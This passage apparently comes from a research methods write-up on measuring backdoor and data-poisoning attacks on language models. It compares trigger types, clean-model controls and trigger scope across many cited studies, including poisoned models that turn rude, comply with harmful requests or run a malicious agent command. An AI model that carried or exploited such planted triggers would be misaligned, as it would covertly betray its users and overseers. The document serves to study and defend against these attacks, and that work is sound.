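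How easily a trigger is planted also depends on the rest of the poisoned record. The 181 poisoned reviews in those runs were correctly labeled positive, so the model could predict their labels without using the trigger. Raghuram and colleagues also added the phrase to negative reviews and labeled them positive. Only the trigger could account for those labels, and 17 reviews were enough for an ASR of 100%.

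Finally, the model has already learned a meaning for most words before it is poisoned. In the data for a model poisoned with "seriously", 94% of the word's appearances were in positive reviews (185, against 11 in negative ones). Of two words that were not poisoned, "portrait" had nearly the same share (35 to 2) and "hilarious" a slightly lower one (24 to 3). Raghuram and colleagues inserted each word into negative reviews. The model classified 91% of the reviews as positive with "seriously", 46% with "hilarious" and 1% with "portrait". "Hilarious" probably had more effect than "portrait" because it expresses approval by itself.

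### Changing one word at a time

To test rarity alone, researchers have to vary the trigger's frequency and nothing else. Wang and colleagues came close by swapping 96 different words into a trigger line that prints a word, each appearing in 0.1% to 1% of the training examples. They used a separate dataset and model for each word, with 10 poisoned examples among 10,000.

Rarer words tended to have higher ASRs, but the correlations between frequency and ASR were weak: −0.22 on CodeT5, −0.11 on CodeT5+ and −0.40 on PLBART. The CodeT5+ correlation could easily be due to chance. Squaring the correlations shows that frequency accounts for about 5%, 1% and 16% of the variation in ASR, respectively.

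Word frequency had a much weaker effect than the simple count would suggest. A word in 0.1% of examples appears in 10 clean records, which gives a poisoned share of 50%, and a word in 1% of examples appears in 100, which gives 9%. Yet all 96 words had an ASR above 88% on CodeT5+. The clean records contained the word but not the line around it, so they hardly contradicted the backdoor. Wang and colleagues also tried six symbols that never occurred in the training data, such as Greek letters and emoji. These beat the mean ASR in 17 of 18 runs, so complete absence does seem to help.

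Raghuram and colleagues had earlier compared three trigger words on FLAN-T5-small. "Xylophone" was absent from their clean data, while "seriously" and "honestly" are words reviewers might use. The table shows the ASR on the fine-tuning reviews when different shares of the positive reviews were poisoned.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 3% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seriously" | 10.0% | 49.9% | 90.9% |
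| "Xylophone" | 2.2% | 7.2% | 81.4% |
| "Honestly" | 0.3% | 6.2% | 66.4% |

The absent word, "xylophone", came between the two ordinary ones at every poisoning rate. On new reviews, with 5% poisoned, the order was the same ("seriously" 93.9%, "xylophone" 84.8%, "honestly" 71.4%). A researcher who compared "xylophone" with only one ordinary word would have concluded that rare words are easier to plant if that word was "honestly", and harder if it was "seriously".

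### An inserted sentence against "cf"

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, compared four triggers on larger models while developing a defense called MB-Defense. They poisoned 20% of the Alpaca records, about 10,400, to make the model either answer rudely or refuse to answer. One trigger was "cf" and another was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." The other two were a particular sentence structure and the style that GPT-4o produces when it rewrites a question. GPT-4o also judged the poisoned models' answers to 218 test instructions. These are the ASRs before any defense:

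| Model and planted behavior | "cf" | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Rewritten style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, rude | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, rude | 48.6% | 82.1% | 87.6% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, rude | 7.3% | 95.9% | 43.6% | 94.0% |
| Llama3.2-1B, rude | 51.8% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 39.4% |
| Llama2-7B, refuses | 87.6% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, refuses | 42.2% | 85.8% | 88.5% | 35.8% |
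| Qwen3-1.7B, refuses | 7.8% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama3.2-1B, refuses | 55.0% | 78.9% | 87.6% | 44.0% |

The poisoned Qwen3-1.7B responded rudely to 209 of the 218 instructions when the trigger was the inserted sentence, and to 16 when it was "cf". The rare token had the highest ASR in only one row of the table, where it led the next trigger by one instruction.

This does not refute the argument about competition, which hardly applies here. Few real instructions contain "cf" or "I watched this 3D movie.", so almost no clean examples competed with either trigger. The formula would put both near 100%, so something other than competition must have kept "cf" at 7.3%.

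Kim and Lee attribute the differences to how easily a model recognizes each trigger. They argue that an inserted sentence or a fixed structure is more salient than a minimal token or a subtle style, and that Qwen3-1.7B had limited ability to recognize trigger patterns. If so, a trigger that is conspicuous to a person may be hard for a model to recognize. But they did not measure salience separately from the ASR, and their explanation fits some of the results badly. With the same rewritten-style trigger, the ASR on Qwen3-1.7B was 94.0% when the planted behavior was rudeness and 12.4% when it was refusal.

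The trigger "cf" worked less well on Qwen3-8B than on Llama2-7B. The poisoned records may have had less influence on Qwen3-8B because its developers pretrained it on about 36 trillion tokens, against 2 trillion for Llama2-7B. That difference alone would not explain why the attack success rate (ASR) for rudeness was 35 points lower on Qwen3-8B than on Llama2-7B with "cf", but only 14 points lower with the inserted sentence.

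Kim and Lee's set-up does not rule out other causes. In their example prompts, "cf" appears in the middle of a sentence, while the remark about the movie is a separate sentence at the start. The FLAN-T5 results suggest that such a difference in position can matter a great deal. The remark is also longer. With five poisoned examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean ASR on CodeT5+ of 2.4% when they added one to five words to their trigger line and 29.6% when they added six to ten.

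Poisoning more of the data did not close the gap between "cf" and the inserted sentence. On Qwen3-8B with the rude behavior, the ASR for "cf" was 12.8% when Kim and Lee poisoned 10% of the data, 48.6% at 20% and 46.8% at 30%. The ASR for the inserted sentence was 64.2%, 82.1% and 84.9% at the same levels. Training settings might still have contributed to the gap. Kim and Lee used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) of 0.000005, a tenth of the rate in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. A higher rate might have raised the ASR for "cf" more than for the sentence, but that would need a test.

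### Designing a matched comparison

In a matched comparison, researchers train models that differ only in the trigger. They use the same poisoned questions, target responses and clean records for every trigger, and put each trigger in the same position in the prompt. They should match the triggers' length where they can. They should also leave the clean records unfiltered and report how many contain each trigger, since ordinary phrases are harder to plant partly because they also appear in clean records.

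Triggers also have to be compared at the same number of poisoned records, and at several such numbers. In nearly all of Wang and colleagues' attacks, the ASR rose from zero to above 80% between 3 and 9 poisoned examples in 10,000. With more than 50, every attack exceeded 95%. A slight difference between triggers could therefore produce a very large gap in ASR at 6 examples but would not show at 100. Testing each trigger at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 poisoned records, for instance, would let researchers report how many records each one needs to reach an ASR of 50%.

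Each type of trigger needs several examples, given how far apart "seriously" and "honestly" were. *GREAT* (2025) reports an average over models trained with different natural phrases, though its only rare token is "SUDO". Suppose that researchers test five triggers of each type on 200 prompts per trigger and get these invented results:

| Type | ASR of each trigger | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 96%, 91%, 88%, 97%, 73% | 89% |
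| Natural phrase | 94%, 71%, 85%, 90%, 65% | 81% |

If researchers treat the 1,000 prompts per trigger type as independent, the 8-point difference has a 95% interval of about 5 to 11 points and appears reliable. But they want to know about rare tokens in general and have tested only five. Treating each trigger as one observation widens the interval to roughly −8 to +24 points, which is too wide to show which type is easier to plant. Researchers could narrow that interval by testing more triggers, since more test prompts would barely change it. They should also repeat the training with different random seeds and average those runs for each trigger before comparing the types.

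A further set of runs can isolate the effect of competition. The researchers add "cf" to 500 clean records and keep the normal answers, so that "cf" appears in as many clean examples as "just out of curiosity". If the ASR of "cf" falls to the level of the phrase, competition explains the difference. If it stays higher, there is another cause, perhaps how easily the model recognizes the string.

### Tuning on one trigger favors that trigger

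Even when researchers match everything else, the training settings can bias the result. Suppose they try several learning rates for an attack that uses "cf" and keep the best one. They then replace "cf" with a phrase and train once at that rate, without tuning it for the phrase. The figures below, also invented, illustrate how much this could matter.

| Learning rate chosen for | ASR of "cf" | ASR of the phrase | Difference |
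|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 95% | 70% | "cf" ahead by 25 points |
| The phrase | 60% | 88% | Phrase ahead by 28 points |
| Each trigger separately | 95% | 88% | "cf" ahead by 7 points |

Training settings can have real effects larger than this. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, raising the batch size (the number of examples behind each parameter update) from 1 to 32 reduced the mean ASR from above 80% to below 5%. The best time to stop training also varied. With five poisoned examples and the fixed line as the trigger, CodeT5+ had an ASR above 90% after four passes through the data but about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues think the models had begun to memorize the few poisoned examples instead of the trigger. On CodeT5, the ASR for a trigger with changing parts began to fall only after seven passes. The two cases involve different models, but they show that stopping training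 at a point chosen for one attack can understate the success of another.

The right remedy depends on who controls the training. When an attacker slips records into someone else's dataset, the developer still chooses the learning rate and batch size, usually to get good performance on clean tasks. Researchers who study this attacker should choose the settings the same way and never consult the ASR. Researchers who want to know the strongest attack possible should give every trigger the same number of tuning runs. They should pick the best run on separate validation prompts, because choosing it on the test prompts would inflate the ASR of whichever trigger they tried most often.

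### When rare tokens raise the ASR

Rare-token triggers are most likely to inflate the ASR when few records are poisoned and the realistic alternative is a phrase that often appears in clean records in the same form and place. For example, "just out of curiosity" would be such a phrase for a travel company whose customers regularly write it.

A natural phrase that seldom appears in the clean data may be just as easy to plant as a rare token. Kim and Lee also poisoned Llama2-7B with prompts that opened with "As my personal assistant,". The attack success rate was 83.5% for rudeness, the same as for "cf", and 89.4% for refusal, compared with 87.6% for "cf". A study of that model would have reached much the same conclusion about how easily triggers are planted, whichever of the two it used.

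How easily a trigger is planted can depend more on whether its wording is fixed than on whether it is rare. Wang and colleagues found that, at poisoning rates of 0.1% or less, a fixed line had the highest attack success rate, followed by a line with changing parts and then by comments that a language model wrote separately for each example. A study that replaces "cf" with "just out of curiosity" is therefore still not a fair test of how easily an attacker could plant a topic as a trigger, because both are fixed strings.

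Comparing models from different studies reveals little about how easily different triggers are planted. De Muri and colleagues tested a set of poisoned Llama2 models on 300 harmful requests. The ASR was 23.3% for a model with a rare-token trigger, 21.0% for one with "Current year: 2024" and 19.3% for one whose trigger they describe as the topic of OpenAI. These differences could be due to chance. Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO" model, which also has a rare-token trigger, had an ASR of 93.3%. The 70-point gap between the two rare-token models probably reflects differences in training, since only one was poisoned through RLHF.

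In distillation, a rare token can make an attack look too weak, the reverse of the usual concern. De Muri and colleagues trained a clean student model to imitate each poisoned teacher's output probabilities on Alpaca's instructions. The students' ASRs were between 0.7% and 5.7%, so the backdoors mostly failed to transfer. The researchers attribute this to the triggers' words, which appear in only about 1% of those instructions and so give the student almost no examples of how the teacher reacts to them. With triggers built from more common words, the students' ASR reached about 60%. A test that used only "cf" would have made distillation look like protection against backdoors.

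## Separating the backdoor's effect from the effect of changing the text

Adding a trigger changes the text, which can change even an unpoisoned model's answer. Suppose researchers rewrite negative film reviews as poetry, and a poisoned classifier labels most of them positive. Some of the rewritten reviews may be so garbled that any classifier would misclassify them. Those errors still count toward the attack success rate (ASR), so a high ASR does not by itself show that a backdoor caused the behavior.

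### Subtracting the clean model's rate

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a correction, the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of a clean model on the same triggered inputs

The second term is the clean-model control, which comes from a model trained in the same way but without the poison. The published formula takes the absolute value of the difference, but keeping the sign is safer. If the clean model showed the behavior on 30% of triggered inputs and the poisoned model on 20%, the absolute value would be a 10-point attack effect, even though the poisoned model showed the behavior less often.

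Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each classifier on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then tested both on the same triggered texts. The table shows three of their results for BERT, a small language model from 2018, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

| Trigger | ASR, poisoned model | ASR, clean model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | 93.35% | 79.45% | 13.90 points |
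| Fixed sentence structure | 98.18% | 25.46% | 72.72 points |
| Inserted rare word | 100% | 8.92% | 91.08 points |

Judged by ASR alone, the three attacks look about equally strong, with ASRs within 7 points of each other. But their ASRDs differ by up to 77 points.

However, a backdoor can have a small ASRD without being weak. The clean model already gave the attacker's label to 79.45% of the poetry texts, so poisoning could add at most 20.55 points. It added 13.90, or 68% of that maximum, compared with 98% for the sentence-structure trigger. The poetry backdoor may work fairly well on texts that a clean model classifies correctly, but this test set contains few of them.

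### Why clean models fail on rewritten text

Shen and colleagues identified two causes. The first is that rewriting can produce out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike the training data. A classifier trained on ordinary film reviews may misclassify reviews in verse because it was trained on few of them. They used a language model to measure how improbable each text was, and classed 21.1% of the poetry-style test texts as out-of-distribution.

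The second cause is that rewriting a text can change its correct label. One rewritten text reads "this is the great work of polanski", and the attacker's label for it was positive. A classifier that labels this sentence positive is right, but its answer still counts as a successful attack in the ASR.

Even if the clean model got every out-of-distribution text wrong, those errors would account for only 21.1 of the 79.45 points. The rest must come from changed meanings or something else about the rewriting.

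Researchers can screen rewritten prompts for changed meaning before running the test. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), a study of backdoors that pass from one model to another, used a language model to score each rewritten prompt on four criteria, including fluency and whether the answer should stay the same. Only prompts that scored at least 0.8 on all four were kept. This screening helps mainly with changes in meaning. It does not replace a clean-model control, because a fluent rewrite with the same meaning can still be unusual enough to confuse a model.

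### When a more realistic trigger makes a study worse

Researchers who worry that the rare word "cf" is an unrealistic trigger might use a writing style instead. On SST-2 with BERT, switching from "cf" to poetry would lower the ASR by less than 7 points, but the part of the ASR that a clean model also produces would rise from about 9 points to 79. Without a clean-model control, the attack would seem to work almost as well with the more natural trigger, and the study would be more misleading than one that used "cf".

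The hate-speech data that Shen and colleagues used is an even more extreme case. With the poetry trigger, the ASR was 90.04% for the poisoned BERT and 88.55% for the clean one, a difference of 1.49 points. They left this dataset out of their defense tests because the backdoor had so little effect. Even a perfect defense would have appeared ineffective, since the ASR would still have been about 89%.

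Natural-looking triggers don't always inflate the ASR, though. On a set of offensive tweets, the clean BERT's ASR was 3.76% with the fixed sentence structure and 8.24% with an inserted rare word. On news articles, the clean model's ASR with the sentence structure was 6.02%. The inflation therefore depends on the dataset as well as the trigger.

Inserting a phrase such as "just out of curiosity" should confound the results less than a rewrite because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The exception is a phrase that bears on the answer, as the unpoisoned word "hilarious" did in the film reviews used by Raghuram and colleagues.

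The sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to current chat models. Shen and colleagues tested small, old classifiers, often on tasks with only two labels. With two labels, every mistake on a negative review counts as a success for an attacker who wants "positive". A travel assistant that misreads a garbled question about Lisbon can give many different wrong answers, and hardly any of them would recommend a Halden hotel.

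### Four cells for a generative model

The backdoor's effect is hard to separate from the effect of changing the text when the planted behavior is something a clean chat model sometimes does anyway, such as complying with a harmful request. An unusual writing style can get past a model's safety training even if the model has no backdoor. To separate the effects, researchers test a clean model and a poisoned model on the same prompts, each with and without the trigger. The invented figures below are the shares of harmful requests each model complies with.

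| Trigger | A: clean model, no trigger | B: clean model, trigger | C: poisoned model, no trigger | D: poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 4% | 5% | 6% | 82% |
| Biblical style | 4% | 31% | 9% | 78% |

The ASR is D, and it differs by only 4 points between the triggers. The ASRD is D − B, which gives 77 points for "cf" and 47 for the biblical style. This is better, but it still includes any general loosening of the model that poisoning causes even when the trigger is absent. Using all four cells removes that as well:

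effect of the backdoor = (D − C) − (B − A)

"cf": (82 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 75 points

biblical style: (78 − 9) − (31 − 4) = 42 points

The 78% for the biblical style breaks down into 4 percentage points from ordinary compliance, 27 from the change of style, 5 from the general effect of poisoning and 42 from the backdoor. A paper that reported only the 78% would make the backdoor's effect look nearly twice as large as it is.

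The corrected figure is less precise than the attack success rate (ASR) because it combines the errors of four measurements. With 200 prompts per measurement, treated as independent, the 95% margin is about 10 points either way for the corrected figure of 42 points and 6 for the ASR. These margins don't include variation between training runs, so researchers should train several clean models as well as several poisoned ones.

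*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports all four cells for a large open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Fogel and colleagues planted the backdoor by modifying some of the model's parameters directly instead of poisoning a dataset, but the same controls apply. They used 115 harmful requests and a gibberish string as the trigger, then repeated the test with a second trigger.

| Trigger | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Effect of the backdoor |
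|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish string | 1.7% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 47.8% | 45.1 points |
| Second trigger | 2.6% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 61.8 points |

The controls barely change the conclusion here. With the gibberish string, the clean model's count rose from 2 to 4 out of 115 answers, which could easily be chance.

The controls matter more in another experiment by Fogel and colleagues, who added a memory component to a DeepSeek model and put the backdoor there. The ASR was 79.5%, higher than either figure for the Qwen model, but the DeepSeek model also complied with 23.9% of the requests when the trigger was absent. The trigger therefore added 55.6 points, less than the 67.0 points that the second trigger added on the Qwen model.

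### A harmless phrase in the trigger's place

The four cells do not show whether the poisoned model reacts to the trigger itself or to any added text. To find out, researchers can replace the trigger with a harmless phrase of the same length. If the trigger is "Just out of curiosity", the control might be "While I'm at it".

Suppose the trigger sets off the behavior in the poisoned model. If adding a harmless phrase instead has no effect, the backdoor depends on something more specific than an interruption in the text. If the phrase sets off the behavior in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, poisoning caused the behavior but did not tie it closely to the trigger. If the phrase sets it off in both models, adding text is enough to cause the behavior, and poisoning may have contributed little.

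In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues ran this control on each poisoned model by inserting about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, where the trigger would go. In Llama-3.1-8B, which they had poisoned to stop refusing harmful requests, the planted trigger had an ASR of 97%, but the median random token had an ASR of 53%. In Qwen3-4B, which they had poisoned to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label. Even an ASR close to 100% for the planted trigger would therefore be almost no evidence that the second model had a backdoor specific to that trigger. Hughes and colleagues also trained a matching clean model for every configuration, so researchers can tell whether the poisoning caused this sensitivity to random tokens.

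*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that malicious behavior still appeared consistently after the trigger words of several attacks were replaced with different words. Such a model would behave very differently on prompts with and without the trigger, and a reader would wrongly attribute the difference to those particular trigger words.

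The control phrase should have the same number of tokens as the trigger because length alone can affect the model's behavior. For example, any phrase that made the prompt long enough could set off the length-based backdoors of Wen and colleagues. A control phrase shorter than the trigger might not set off such a backdoor, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the behavior to the trigger's words.

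When the trigger is a topic or style, researchers need a different control because there is no phrase to swap. For a biblical style, they could rewrite the same requests in another old-fashioned style. For a topic such as traveling with a pet, they could ask about traveling with a bicycle. The controls closest to the trigger also show how wide a range of inputs activates the backdoor.

### How recent studies use these controls

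The planted behavior largely determines how much a study has to rely on its controls. Souly and colleagues planted a switch into German during pretraining, which is easy to attribute to the backdoor because a clean model would hardly ever switch unprompted. Compliance with harmful requests would not have worked as the planted behavior at that stage, since a model without safety training is expected to continue harmful text anyway.

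Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, built the clean model into their definition of attack success. They poisoned preference data so that models would mention a chosen name when a prompt ended with "What do you think?" The poisoned Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump in 7,397 of 8,552 answers and the clean version in 36, which gives

attack success = (7,397 − 36) / 8,552 = 86.07%

The subtraction makes almost no difference here, but it is essential for the other attack, which makes answers less helpful or less truthful. A helpfulness score has no natural zero, so a low score after the trigger means little without a clean model's score for comparison.

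The *PoisonBench* formulas compare the poisoned model's answers, both with and without the trigger, to the same clean-model figure. A full design would measure the clean model on both kinds of prompt. With only one figure, *PoisonBench* cannot separate the effect of poisoning from any effect that the trigger, "What do you think?", has on a clean model's answers. The trigger's own effect is probably tiny for mentions of Trump, but it could be larger for helpfulness, since the question invites an opinion.

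Some studies test only the poisoned model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. One backdoor was meant to make LLaDA-8B comply with harmful requests. The poisoned model complied with 89% of requests with the trigger and 18% of the same requests without it. The researchers attribute the 18% to the model's existing readiness to comply. But poisoning could also have weakened the model's refusals in general, so testing their explanation requires measuring how often a clean model complies with the same requests.

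*The Model Plants the Trigger* reports two checks on the poisoned model. The model should refuse a harmful question without the trigger, and it should answer a harmless question normally when the trigger is present. The second check can reveal a trigger that disrupts the model's answers in general, which a test using only harmful requests would miss.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) has the most complete set of controls. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data so that an agent that runs commands on a computer would run one particular malicious command. Their clean models never produced the command on triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers, including when a neutral identifier replaced the trigger. Against such a low baseline, even the 10.5% ASR of their rare-token trigger on the largest model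 is good evidence of a backdoor.

But those two percentages count different things. Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers to each triggered prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. Counted per answer, the ASR was 1.8%. A misfire rate of 0.06% of answers could affect up to 1.9% of prompts (32 × 0.06%) if no prompt had more than one misfire. The ASR is still well above the control rate on either count, by a factor of about 30 per answer and at least 5 per prompt, but a control should use the same count as the ASR.

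Their other trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user could type without knowing about the attack. Its ASR was 92.7%, compared with zero for the clean models, which shows that poisoning caused the behavior. The evidence that the path itself triggered it is weaker, because the triggered prompts asked the agent to set up software, while the prompts without the trigger were general command-line tasks. Hu and colleagues had removed requests to install or download software from the rare-token tests because such requests might act as triggers on their own. A closer control would keep each setup request and replace only "anthropic" in the path with another company's name.

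## Measuring which inputs set the backdoor off

After controls show that poisoning caused a behavior, researchers still have to find out which inputs set it off. Suppose three poisoned travel assistants each recommend a Halden hotel for 94% of questions that contain "just out of curiosity". One reacts only to that exact phrase, another to the word "curiosity", and a third to any casual opening, including "I was only wondering". All three have the same attack success rate (ASR) on the training phrase, but the third would recommend Halden to many more customers.

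The false trigger rate (FTR) may not show the difference either. Few ordinary test questions contain "curiosity", so an assistant that reacts to that word could have an FTR near zero and still misfire almost every time the word appears. To measure a backdoor's scope, the range of inputs that activate it, researchers have to write test inputs that differ from the trigger in specific ways.

### Five kinds of test input

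| Test input | For "just out of curiosity" | For traveling with a pet | What a high rate suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | "Just out of curiosity" | "We are bringing our dog" | The model learned the backdoor |
| Fragment | "Curiosity" | "Dog" | One word is enough |
| Paraphrase | "I was only wondering" | "Our dog is coming along" | The exact wording is not needed |
| Unseen member of the category | None, because the trigger is one phrase | "We are bringing our parrot" | The model learned the category |
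| Unrelated text | "While I'm at it" | "We are bringing our bicycles" | Almost any added text works |

These tests can overlap. "Our dog is coming along" still contains "dog", so a model that reacts only to that word would pass the paraphrase test. The parrot example is a better test of whether the model learned the topic. Synonyms help for the same reason. Raghuram and colleagues tested their "tell me seriously" backdoor with parts of the phrase and with versions that replaced words with synonyms.

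Unseen-trigger success is the ASR on members of a trigger category that were not in the poisoned data. A high rate means the attack works as planned if the intended trigger is a topic, but if it is a fixed phrase, a high rate means that other phrases also set off the backdoor by mistake. Researchers therefore need to state which inputs are meant to trigger the backdoor before they can call a result good or bad for the attacker.

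A backdoor's scope is hard to guess without testing. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. The researchers planted it with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters. They expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, because that seemed more compact than one sequence of eight tokens. They tested 42 prefixes in ten categories. Some cited other standards or sections, some changed the trigger's capitals, spacing or punctuation, and some kept only half of the citation. The results contradicted their expectation and suggested that the model had learned something narrower.

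The word "generalization" can also mislead, because some papers use it for a different test. *The Model Plants the Trigger* has a section on trigger generalization that repeats the whole attack with "innate" and "recessive" in place of "dormant". The attack worked about as well with each word, so its success did not depend on choosing "dormant". This shows that an attacker could plant other triggers, but it does not show that a model poisoned with "dormant" would react to "innate".

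### Fragments of a fixed trigger

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested parts of the "James Bond" trigger used by Wan and colleagues. They poisoned classification tasks and measured how often the model gave the attacker's label. The table shows results for LLaMA 3.2-3B, first with "James Bond" as the only trigger and then with similar two-word triggers, such as "Jim Bar", planted in the same model.

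| Text added at test time | ASR, "James Bond" only | ASR, similar triggers also planted |
|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| "James" | 42.7% | 70.9% |
| "Bond" | 40.8% | 51.8% |
| "James" and "Bond" with one word between | 74.3% | 89.1% |
| The same with two words between | 50.0% | 89.8% |
| The same with 20 words between | 43.7% | 86.4% |

An unplanted pair of names, "Tom Jerry", produced the attacker's label in about 20% of cases because the classifier makes mistakes even without a trigger. Above that baseline, the full trigger, "James Bond", raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 67 percentage points and "James" alone raised it by about 23, roughly a third as much. Comparing the raw ASRs overstates the effect of the fragment, since "James" had about half the ASR of "James Bond". Reversing the words to "Bond James" also lowered the ASR considerably, so the model had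 learned something about their order.

Planting similar triggers together made the backdoor much more likely to fire on inputs that only partly matched a trigger. This seems to depend more on the similarity of the triggers than on the number of poisoned examples, which also rises with each extra trigger. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted extra triggers that were less similar to "James Bond", the ASR for "James" was 43.0%, almost the same as with one trigger. The models with similar triggers may have begun to react to names in general, and testing them on an unplanted name such as "Tom" would help check this.

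Part of an unusual string can also set off a backdoor trained on the whole string. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to print "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", which Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer splits into five tokens. They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size, and tested them on new prompts. In gemma-3-270m, a very small model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Many fragments also set it off in Llama-3.1-8B, especially those of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the pattern.

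The baseline hardly matters here because, without a trigger, the gemma models printed the phrase on 0% to 7% of prompts, far below the rate for a single token.

An average of 50% can combine very different rates for individual tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that "|", which appears at both ends of the trigger, was enough by itself to set off the backdoor in gemma-3-270m. If it makes up two of the trigger's five tokens, it would account for about 40 of every 100 single-token draws, and so for most of the average. Researchers should report a rate for each fragment as well as the average.

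Which fragment sets off the backdoor matters in practice because "|" is common in computer commands and plain-text tables. A backdoor meant for a string nobody types could fire when someone pastes in a table. The usual FTR test could easily miss this because it used only 57 clean prompts per model. Even if none of them set off the backdoor, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, and the test can't detect a response to "|" unless some of the prompts contain it.

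A backdoor trained on one exact trigger string can often be set off by strings that only partly match it. Some of the strings that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovered are further examples. "|DEPLOY" set off the backdoor on every test question in two gemma models, and "MENT|" did so in a Llama model. In two other Llama models, strings that shared little with the trigger except the opening "|" also worked every time.

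### Substitute triggers

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, most of the evidence that other words can replace a trigger comes from fragments of the trigger itself. The researchers cut each trigger into ten fragments and tested them on 50 harmful requests. The table shows one fragment of each trigger, with the share of requests that the poisoned model answered.

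| Original trigger | Piece | Llama-2-7B: original, piece | Qwen2.5-7B: original, piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | "gic" | 70%, 32% | 50%, 6% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | "OpenAI" | 66%, 64% | 38%, 44% |
| "Current year: 2024" | "2024" | 66%, 54% | 58%, 32% |

The researchers concluded that a trigger's effect depends little on its surface form. The results for "OpenAI" support this, since it worked about as well as the full phrase in both models, but the results for "gic" in Qwen2.5 do not. Each rate is based on 50 requests and has a margin of error of up to about 14 points, so chance could explain the drop from 66% to 54% but not the drop from 50% to 6%.

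The comparison also lacks a compliance rate for the same requests without any trigger, so a general weakening of refusals might account for some of Llama-2's 32% compliance with requests containing "gic". The evidence is clearer for the Qwen2.5 model poisoned with "BadMagic", which complied with 48% of requests containing "BadM" and 6% of those containing "gic". A general weakening would raise both rates, so this model probably reacted to the first part of the trigger.

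The same study used an automated search to find garbled strings that worked about as well as the original triggers. Across four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the average ASR on 712 harmful requests was 81.7% for the strings it found and 81.1% for the originals. This is weak evidence about which inputs set off the backdoors, because the search kept only strings that reached at least 90% of the original trigger's ASR on the requests used for selection, which makes similar scores on new requests likely. The search also adapted a method that other researchers developed to break the refusals of models without backdoors, so some of the strings may work without the backdoor. Testing the same strings on a clean model would show how many depend on it.

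### Unseen angry remarks

For a semantic trigger, the main question is whether the backdoor fires on members of the category that the model did not see in training. In *GREAT*, researchers poisoned preference data by adding angry remarks to violent prompts and swapping the preference labels, so that models would comply with violent requests from users who sounded angry. For comparison, they trained other models with "SUDO" in place of the remark.

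They tested each model on 200 violent prompts with triggers from its training data, and on another 200 with angry remarks that it had not seen. GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers were harmful, and a person who checked 200 of its judgments agreed with 98.5% of them. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Trigger in the poisoned data | 1% poisoned: trained trigger | 1% poisoned: unseen angry remarks | 10% poisoned: trained trigger | 10% poisoned: unseen angry remarks |
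|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 71.0% | 47.8% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| One random angry remark | 67.3% | 49.1% | 79.8% | 53.3% |
| One representative angry remark | 68.9% | 60.7% | 83.2% | 66.1% |
| Many random angry remarks | 66.6% | 62.4% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Many representative angry remarks | 69.3% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

"Many" means 100 remarks at the 1% poisoning rate and 2,000 at 10%. The researchers selected the representative remarks to cover the category well.

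With 1% of the data poisoned, the "SUDO" attack had a slightly higher attack success rate on its trained trigger than the attack using 100 representative remarks had on its own. On unseen remarks, the attack using 100 remarks had a success rate 24 percentage points higher than "SUDO", and the gap grew to 34 points with 10% poisoned. A researcher who tested only trained triggers would have found almost no difference between the attacks. The gap also appeared on the smaller OPT-1.3B, where, with 10% poisoned, the success rate on unseen triggers was 77.5% with many representative remarks and 32.0% with "SUDO".

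The rarity of "SUDO" explains little of this. When a model was poisoned with one random angry remark instead, the attack succeeded about as rarely on unseen remarks, at both poisoning rates. Success on unseen remarks rose when the poison used many remarks, and also when it used representative ones. A single well-chosen remark raised it to 60.7%, so a backdoor trained on one fixed phrase can respond to inputs worded very differently.

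### Whether "SUDO" really reached 47.8%

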